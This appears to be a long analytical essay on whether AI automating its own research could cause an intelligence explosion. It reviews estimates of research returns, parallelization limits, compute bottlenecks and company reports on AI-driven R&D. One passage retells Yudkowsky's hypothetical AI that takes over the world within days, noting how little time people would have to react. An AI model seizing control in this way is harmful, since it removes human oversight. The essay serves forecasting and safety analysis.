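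Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks how long high returns would last. He notes that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's 2014 book, which calculates how fast AI improves by dividing the design effort going into it by the difficulty of improving it. In one of Bostrom's calculations, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom expected the difficulty to stay low, partly because engineers could quickly simplify the first brain emulation and partly because an AI could learn from larger libraries. Thorstad finds both gains plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough.

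### Estimates of r for software

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates of r for software and adds a new one. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for chess by following the program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024, counting a gain of about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated r for several fields of AI, measuring research by the number of people who had published papers in each field. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) compared how fast software doubled in different fields with how fast research grew. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then adjusted a computer vision estimate for the conditions of an intelligence explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

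| Source | Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Forethought | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
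| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none | 1 to 4 |

Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1, and no range lies entirely below it. Their range for reinforcement learning is even wider, from 0.38 to 2.71.

The Forethought figure is a central estimate that depends heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden started from 1.4, an estimate of how many times training efficiency in computer vision doubled each time the number of researchers doubled. They doubled it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. Then they lowered it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains by moving to larger machines. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 to allow for ideas becoming scarcer by 2030, which left 1.2,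 compared with 4 for someone who accepted only the upward adjustments.

Their r is also lower than the others by design, because it counts only the share of research that comes from thinking and excludes experiments. Without this discount, the same median settings would give an r of 2.4.

### How large an explosion might be

Davidson and Houlden used their r to forecast the size of an explosion. They imagined an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its stock of chips stays the same. They guessed that this would immediately speed up software progress by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. After that, r determines whether the pace rises or falls.

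Davidson and Houlden also estimated how much software can improve before it reaches a limit. Training an AI that can fully automate AI research might take 10²⁸ operations, while a person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10²⁴, so software could probably improve about ten-thousand-fold before AI learns as efficiently as people do. People are probably far from the limit too, because they live too briefly to learn everything their brains could hold and spend much of their time on things other than AI research. Davidson and Houlden allowed for a total improvement of between 6 and 16 factors of ten, and admitted that this involved a fair amount of guesswork.

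In about 60 percent of their simulations, the explosion fits more than three years of AI progress into one year, and in about 20 percent, more than ten. They measure these years by the recent pace of progress from chips and software combined, and attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of combined progress equals six years of software progress.

At the median settings, most of the speed comes from the initial jump. In their model, r falls each time software doubles and reaches zero at the limit, so an r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. By then, according to their formula, the feedback has raised the pace by less than half. In Yudkowsky's local scenario, by contrast, most of the speed comes from the feedback, which would require an r that starts much higher or takes much longer to fall.

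### Efficiency and capability

Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many tasks, all of which must be done. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. The numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed.

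An explosion requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability, so the lower of the two determines whether growth accelerates. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, for example, the project still has to wait for people to finish the other 10 percent, however efficient the AI becomes. If AI learns to do every task but never gets more efficient, the same chips do the same total amount of work, spread over more tasks. The number of researchers then stays fixed while ideas become harder to find, and progress slows.

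To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli combined four measures of how much less compute AI needs for the same result and found that efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Research staff at leading companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Efficiency therefore doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of research staff.

The capability returns depend on METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. Based on how long different tasks take people, each doubling should automate about 60 percent of the work that only people can still do. This gives capability returns of 3.45, which means that each doubling of cumulative research raises the maximum research the human staff could support with unlimited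 AI labour about 11-fold.

The figure of 60 percent comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli had used all 27 tasks longer than one hour, the capability returns would have been about 1.4. Ord also warns that an AI's time horizon could become infinite without the AI becoming generally intelligent, because an infinite horizon would mean only that the AI never fails at the kinds of task in the test.

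Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers.

| Which returns are above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion occurs | 49 percent |
| Capability only | 37 percent |
| Efficiency only | 7 percent |
| Neither | 7 percent |

The 49 percent is the share of simulations that explode when the inputs cover the range of published evidence. Tadepalli states that it is not the probability of an explosion, and the evidence is too noisy to support a precise one. A more robust result, according to Tadepalli, is that efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. At the central estimate, reducing efficiency returns by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion in the model.

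The model leaves out the compute that experiments need. It also treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as only a more efficient worker, and assumes that AI never fully automates research. It is therefore a poor guide to what would happen after full automation, the starting point for most other estimates of r.

### How soon the pace could rise tenfold

Chan and colleagues start from full automation and ask how long it would take for progress to become ten times faster. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's figures for three fields gives them a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. A tenfold increase in pace takes 8.5 doublings. They assume the first takes 4.5 months, about as long as recent doublings of training efficiency, and round up to nine doublings:

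4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. This holds only if AI does all the research, r stays constant, and neither compute nor data slows the work. It also requires the effective number of researchers to grow in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. On the other hand, they leave out any immediate speedup when AI takes over the research, which Davidson and Houlden put at about eightfold.

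A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas in most fields researchers get in one another's way. This matters because r determines only whether progress speeds up, while λ also affects how quickly. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months instead of 17. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6, it takes about 37 months.

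Ord's main addition is the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next, but real AI systems improve in rounds. Ord proves that ability can become infinite in finite time only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total, which requires the rounds to keep getting shorter.

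If each round of improvement takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. If the second round instead takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, and the fourth a quarter as long, the total time grows without limit. In that case, no finite improvement per round can add up to infinite improvement in a finite time.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. Changing the instructions around a model can take seconds, but designing a better way to pretrain one takes months. He finds it quite plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, settle into very fast exponential growth once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off. During the exponential stage, a leader's proportional advantage would stop widening. With rounds of fixed length, progress could keep accelerating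 only if each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last.

This makes the tenfold pace harder to reach. At that pace, software doubles about every two weeks. If a round took three months, it would have to improve software about a hundredfold.

### Why the data can't settle it

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 partly because researchers disagree about how fast software has improved. Tadepalli's four measures of yearly improvement range from about 1.1 times, for improvements that work equally well at any scale, to 3.2 times, for the cost of running language models. Dividing each growth rate by the same rate of staff growth gives an r between 0.1 and 1.4. The sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found among leading models would give an r of about 2.1.

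Which researchers are counted makes just as much difference. Staff at leading companies more than doubled each year after 2022, but research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23 percent a year. Using the slower rate would raise Tadepalli's figure for efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 4. Neither count is obviously right, because companies use ideas from universities and neighbouring fields, but much outside research has little effect on their models.

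Even decades of careful data can't easily separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder problems when research and its results both rise smoothly. Erdil and colleagues found this in Bloom's data for the US economy, where the two series match so closely that 67 years of figures are worth about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. They could still estimate r, but only by assuming that the research they counted had an effect, for which the data provided only weak evidence.

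One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implies that past software progress depended on growing compute. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out progress made after pretraining, and counting it would raise r. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

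A period of accelerating progress also wouldn't prove that r will stay above 1. Ord describes an AI whose ability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. This is faster than exponential growth, but if the pattern continued, ability would never become infinite. The returns measured over any finite period could come from an explosion that will continue or from one that is about to end.

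AI companies could supply some of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. Tadepalli would start with how fast the leading models become more efficient, because that rate matters more than any other number in the simulations. Knowing it exactly would still remove only 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

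## What more copies and faster thinking can speed up

In Jones's equation, adding researchers always speeds up research, however many there are already. Shulman and Sandberg's argument about late software is less optimistic about large teams. *Why early singularities are softer* argues that AI may arrive long after the hardware for it because research has a serial bottleneck: some steps must follow one another, which limits its speed. Sandberg thought that 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten. Yet the explosion he expected once AI arrived depends on running many copies of the AI on spare hardware. If extra people add so little, extra copies might not add much either.

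Sandberg gave several reasons for the bottleneck: new algorithms are very rare, they take insights that don't come faster to a larger team, and nobody can move on from an experiment before the results are in. Rarity by itself would not hold copies back. If each researcher has a one-in-a-million chance each day of finding a missing idea, a thousand people will wait almost three years for it on average, while a million copies will wait about a day. Copies face the same bottleneck as people only where an idea depends on an earlier idea or on an experiment that takes time.

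The claim about 10,000 people is also weaker than it sounds, since any λ below 1 makes it true. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6, ten times as many researchers make progress four times as fast, so the larger team does four years of the smaller team's work in one year. By the same rule, a million copies would work 63 times as fast as a thousand people. They would finish ten years of research in eight weeks, rather than the half a week it would take if speed rose in proportion to the number of researchers. That would still be an abrupt explosion, but it assumes that the rule holds for a thousandfold increase in researchers, which nobody has observed.

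### Steps that must come in order

Yudkowsky treats time as an economic resource and calls it "serial causal depth", meaning the ability of events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before someone discovered electricity.

Yudkowsky's main example is Intel, which spent about 17 percent of its revenue on research and development. Doubling the number of researchers to produce new chips twice as fast would have been expensive but possible, and Intel had not done it. Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on others that it had yet to make. If none of them had depended on earlier discoveries, twice as many researchers would have found them in half the time. Shulman, commenting on a draft, suggested that Intel may also have been waiting for discoveries from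 outside the company. Doubling the research budget also might not have paid for itself, so Intel's choice is only weak evidence about how far research can run in parallel.

Computers can carry out far more steps in sequence than people can. If humans had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10¹² remarks in sequence. A 2013 processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ steps in sequence in one day. But each of those steps does very little, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, and a language model needs billions of them to produce one token.

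Tokens are therefore a better unit for comparing a model with a person. On Epoch AI's figures, a person's thinking in an eight-hour day amounts to about 240,000 tokens. A model that writes 100 tokens a second around the clock produces 36 times as many, so a single copy could get through ten years of one person's working days in about ten weeks. If one token of human thought is equivalent to ten of the model's, the same chain of thought takes about two years. Faster thinking is the most direct answer to the tension in the 2010 argument because it shortens the sequence itself, though the gain is far smaller than one would expect from raw processor speed.

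Yudkowsky could not rule out that the first capable AI would already use a large share of the available computing power and still think more slowly than a person. He suspected that such an AI would have inefficient algorithms, and so would gain a lot from better ones.

He also had a rough test for whether thinking is the slow part of a field. If a laboratory closes at night so that its researchers can sleep, its progress is limited mostly by their time. Astronomers schedule every minute on a large telescope, so they would gain little from thinking twice as fast. AI research is limited by both thinking and equipment, since its researchers sleep but its data centres run all night.

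### How well people pool their thinking

Yudkowsky's first piece of evidence on how much adding more brains helps is a chess game. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" in which more than 50,000 people took part at least once. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have played alone, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves. He said he had never put so much effort into a game.

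Most of those 5,000 people had little to contribute, so the comparison makes Kasparov's win look more impressive than it was. He also read the team's online discussions during the game, while the team had no access to his thoughts. Yudkowsky acknowledged in a footnote that this substantially weakens the evidence.

More broadly, he claims that science gains more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. The number of scientists had grown enormously, yet it seemed to him that the world had changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He considers several explanations. Problems may have become harder at about the rate that fields hired people, or science may depend on long sequences of discoveries. Or human institutions may be at fault, because old scientists hold on to old theories until they retire, and an organisation may have room for only a few "heroes" whose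 ideas count.

Copies of an AI would do much better than people if human institutions are slowing research, but no better if problems get harder or discoveries must come in sequence. Yudkowsky prefers the institutional explanation, though he notes that the sociology of science is not his field. Chip research supports the harder-problems explanation at least as well, since each researcher's contribution to Moore's law fell sharply even though the industry had strong reasons to organise itself well.

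Yudkowsky's two arguments also weaken each other. If Intel limited its hiring because discoveries must come in order, a million copies of an AI would have to wait for those discoveries too. The more he blames human institutions for slow progress, the less Intel's example shows about research itself.

### Faster minds and smarter ones

In "Can Intelligence Explode?" (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, like Chalmers, distinguishes an explosion in speed from one in intelligence. If a simulated society and its whole environment speed up by the same factor, the inhabitants notice no change and make the same discoveries in the same order. Only an outside observer sees the discoveries arrive sooner. If a mind speeds up while its environment doesn't, it has more time to think before each action, so it may also act more intelligently.

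AI researchers with slow experiments would be in this last position. They could spend the equivalent of months planning each experiment, and might need fewer experiments. Suppose a discovery takes a person 1,000 steps of one day each. A mind 30 times as fast takes 33 days. A mind that thinks at human speed but needs only 200 steps, because it avoids false leads, takes 200 days. A mind with both advantages takes about a week. But if almost all of each day is spent waiting for a computer, thinking faster saves almost no time, while avoiding false leads still saves 800 days.

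A developer can copy a trained model exactly, so the copies can also share what they learn far more easily than people can. Yudkowsky points out that none of Kasparov's opponents could analyse a position, copy the resulting state of mind to a hundred others and merge the results.

Identical copies are at a disadvantage when they need to come up with different ideas. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, suggests that a hundred copies of Albert Einstein might not have developed quantum mechanics as quickly as Einstein and Niels Bohr did. According to Trammell, current AI teams are much less varied than human teams of the same size, though developers should eventually be able to vary them more.

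### If a tenth of the work cannot speed up

The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the standard formula for this kind of limit in 1967. If a share s of the time cannot speed up, and n times as many workers divide the rest perfectly, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose a research project would take one researcher 100 days, including ten days of steps that one researcher must do in order. Ninety researchers could finish the other 90 days' work in one day, so the project would take 11 days. With 900 researchers, it would take 10.1 days. The ordered steps would still take ten days, so even unlimited copies could speed up the project at most tenfold.

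| Size of the workforce | Half cannot speed up | A tenth cannot | A hundredth cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 1.8 times faster | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 times larger | 1.98 times | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 1,000 times larger | 2.0 times | 9.9 times | 91 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |

The speedup depends heavily on what happens in those ten days. If they consist entirely of thinking, a model that does 36 working days of thought in a day can finish them in less than seven hours. If five of them are spent waiting for a machine, the project still takes more than five days, which limits the speedup to about nineteenfold.

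*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law and two later results from computing to the work people do with AI. John Gustafson objected to Amdahl's law in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Similarly, a million copies of an AI could try a million ideas at each step and keep the best, so each step would achieve more even though the steps came no faster. But the benefit may be modest. If the value of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. A thousand times as many attempts would therefore increase the best idea's lead over the average by only about half. The gain would be larger if a few ideas were worth vastly more than the rest.

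Fred Brooks observed in 1975 that the effort a team spends on communication rises with the square of its size. Ten people form 45 pairs, but a million AI copies form about 500 billion pairs, so most copies can't consult one another directly.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the share of work that can't be sped up stays the same. But in Tadepalli's model, the share of research that only people can do keeps shrinking as AI improves, though it never disappears. That share might fall from a tenth this year to a hundredth two years later, which would raise the maximum speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold.

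### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell builds the limit into growth models. In the models without it, each extra researcher can add less than the last, but enough researchers could still make any amount of progress in any amount of time. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

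There is, then, a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, and better tools raise it. A good simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at the same time, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets one project use more copies. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". Progress depends on the number of researchers or the limit, whichever is lower.

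Progress after full automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of copies, the usual models are right. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises just fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate.

A small change to Jones's equation lets the ceiling grow as A^θ, where A is the level of software and θ (theta) describes how quickly better software raises the ceiling. When there are more copies than the ceiling allows, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λθ−β), so progress accelerates only if θ is greater than 1/r. For Forethought's r of 1.2, each doubling of software has to raise the ceiling by more than 78 percent. For Ho and Whitfill's language-model estimate of 1.89, the threshold is 44 percent. Nobody knows whether AI research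 meets either condition.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the ceiling has. If so, the 2010 argument misidentifies the bottleneck, and AI copies could be the first researchers numerous enough to reach the ceiling. Copies should also start with a much higher ceiling than people, because they begin with identical training and can share code and records instantly. Trammell expects this gain to be large but to happen only once.

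Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. That is plausible, but losing nine-tenths of a team can do more harm than a tenfold increase does good, particularly if the team is already near the limit of how fast it can progress. Trammell proposes testing the effect of increases directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how far each group gets in a fixed time. Researchers could then find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

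### What the companies measure

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people gave them in October, compared with 23 percent in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

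Agents that often succeed at short tasks can still fail at most long projects. If a project needs ten such tasks in a row, and each has an independent 46 percent chance of success, agents will complete the whole chain unaided about once in 2,400 attempts. At 79 percent, they will complete it about once in eleven. Agents can notice some mistakes and try again, so the real odds are better, but people still do much of the correcting. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Each intervention has to wait for a person, however many agents are running.

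By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably rise more slowly than such figures, because the work that is hardest to automate takes up a growing share of researchers' time.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude did 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the level of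 automation. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous. The exact figure deserves some caution because models from the same family both did the work and graded it.

If 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest went on as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be larger, since AI also helps with the other 74 percent, or smaller if agents take on work that nobody would otherwise have done. A comment on the Redwood Research blog calls the share of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that the speedup also depends on how productive AI is at its tasks and how much the remaining bottlenecks limit progress.

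Thomas Kwa, of METR, argues that a company can write far more code without doing research much faster, although others at METR disagree. When code takes little time to write, a team can test more ideas without finding good ones much more often. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and the rest of their work takes as long as before, even instant coding can at most double the pace of research.

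The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, but the company estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times as large a boost, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making each researcher five times as fast would be enough. Under Amdahl's law, these figures imply that labour accounts for 51 percent of research time in the first case and 63 percent in the second, so infinitely fast researchers would speed up progress by a factor of about 2.1 or 2.7. The eightfold difference between the two estimates therefore comes from a modest difference in labour's share of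 research time.

METR worked inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 to estimate the overall pace of progress, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main benchmark showed a speedup factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Including other developers' models lowered the factor to 1.4.

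A doubling is more than the 26 percent figure would suggest if AI helped with nothing else. Globaia's summary attributes most of the doubling to AI assisting researchers, who still make the most important contributions to training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But because people still direct the work, Anthropic has yet to find out how many copies can usefully do research together without them. Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

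## Whether experiments and training runs hold software progress back

A million copies of an AI researcher could think of a million experiments in an afternoon, but they would still have to run them. Sandberg listed the need to gather empirical information third among the possible limits on an intelligence explosion. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel answered each item on his list in a 2011 article for IEET, and they admitted they were quite uncertain about this one.

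### Scarce scientists or slow nature?

Loosemore and Goertzel give the example of an AI that wants to run on faster chips. It would need a hardware laboratory, where it might have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow. They replied that a clever experimenter might get the same information from a much smaller and quicker test. Their main argument was that experiments have not yet reached their physical speed limits. Companies complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, not that physical processes are too slow. If a shortage of scientists limits research today, it would be an odd coincidence for experiments to have reached their top speed at the same time. More scientists would presumably find faster ways to experiment.

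The coincidence is less odd than it looks, because a well-run laboratory hires researchers until another one would add less than a machine for the same money, then buys the machine, and so ends up short of both. The argument also leaves open how much faster experiments could get, which matters because Loosemore and Goertzel were defending a rise to 100 or 1,000 times human intelligence. At the top of that range, they thought AI might well produce a thousand years of science in a single year, provided that slow experiments did not hold it back, which is the point in dispute.

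Some people object that AI software may be too complex even for an AI to improve. Loosemore and Goertzel's answer has the same weakness. They said the AI could leave its software alone and develop hardware a thousand times faster, but it would then have to wait again for laboratory work such as growing crystals. They expected the explosion to start slowly if the AI needed a supercomputer, because the world could perhaps build hundreds more such machines within a couple of years, but not a million.

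### Telescopes and theorems

Yudkowsky discusses similar questions in the 2013 report as a series of points and counterpoints. The first is that fast thinking may be of little use without fast sensors and manipulators, the equipment for observing the world and acting on it. This equipment improves more slowly than computers do, so researchers whose thinking kept speeding up would soon spend most of their time waiting for it. How much this matters depends on the field. Particle physicists wait years for accelerators and astronomers wait for telescope time, while mathematicians hardly wait for equipment.

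However, instruments may be slow because nobody has had much reason to speed them up. Laboratories that close at night have little use for faster equipment. If thinking became fast and cheap, investors would fund whichever part of research was then the slowest.

But building a new instrument takes much longer than writing a new algorithm. Yudkowsky accepts that construction could keep the whole process slow, as the delayed neutrons did in Fermi's pile. He finally replies that an AI would start with a modern world's worth of data and equipment, including laboratories that make proteins to order. He pictures a high-speed civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection, working out the quickest way to get better tools. In a footnote, he jokes about an AI that takes over the world in four days but has to wait 20,000 subjective years for its proteins. Such an AI would think almost two million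 times as fast as a person.

In that story, people have little time to react because a laboratory can deliver proteins in days. If the AI needed a particle accelerator, people would have years to notice what it was doing.

Neither text has much about the kind of experiment that AI researchers now depend on. Loosemore and Goertzel treat hardware mainly as something to run copies on, and the instruments Yudkowsky discusses are telescopes and robot hands. Today's researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so their main instrument is a data centre. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training of released models.

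AI systems that do research also use chips that could run their experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research compute is fixed, running more agents leaves less for experiments.

### Can researchers replace compute?

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company uses 2 percent more compute per researcher. If σ is 0, it uses compute and researchers in fixed proportions whatever they cost, just as a taxi firm needs one driver for each taxi on the road.

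For an intelligence explosion on existing hardware, the most important question is whether σ is above or below 1. Enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, research has a top speed that no number of researchers can exceed, however clever they are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that this top speed is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the present pace, assuming compute and labour matter equally at the start. The table applies the same formula to different amounts of research labour, with compute fixed.

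| σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times today's | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

The 0.71 comes from a study of American manufacturing, which Epoch AI had used to argue that a software explosion would soon end. Other economic estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which imply top speeds of roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace. Research would slow down again after reaching its top speed, because extra researchers would then add almost nothing while ideas kept getting harder to find.

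*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) combines σ with the growing difficulty of research. When σ is above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition, that r (the returns to research effort) is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research must be above 1. When σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of humans could then cause an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

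Even in the middle case, compute accounts for about two-thirds of the research input, which cuts the effective returns, r, to a third, according to a summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their estimate of r for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63.

### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and the price of compute from the cost of renting chips.

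Their first version measures compute by its amount. Chips had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had bought far more compute per researcher. This gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute would be good substitutes.

The second version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive because the largest training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Their price rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as if they had no alternative. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

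The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. If a test on a small model shows what will work on any larger one, the first version is closer to the truth. If a test has to use, say, 1 percent of the compute of the largest run, the second is closer, and better software doesn't help. Chan and colleagues point out that software that makes every experiment twice as efficient also makes the largest run twice as efficient, so the experiments stay the same size relative to that run.

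The data can't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the data for the second version include no cases of a company choosing to run more or fewer of them. The estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments implies that research compute was nine times training compute, not a third of it. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if it were equally wrong for every company in every year, but nobody has shown that it was.

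The first version's result is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but this one moves σ from above 1 to below it. With equal shares, a σ of 0.89 would limit speed to about 330 times today's, though that limit is too high to matter early in an explosion.

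### Smaller, cheaper or no experiments

Forethought doubts that estimates from manufacturing are a good guide to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to equipment varied by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or millions. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise to make better use of whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise in days or weeks, though they might need experiments to find the best arrangement.

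The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if its whole research staff were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times, which is slightly above the top speed for a σ of 0.71, even without adding any AIs. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that researcher quality matters a great deal even when compute is scarce.

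Researchers can also reduce the compute they need. They can stop unpromising experiments early, design better ones, or make the code run faster. They can also improve the tools and instructions around a finished model without training a new one. Forethought argues that only one of these methods has to work, since AI researchers would switch to whichever needed the least compute. But some methods may soon reach their limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast by using the rest.

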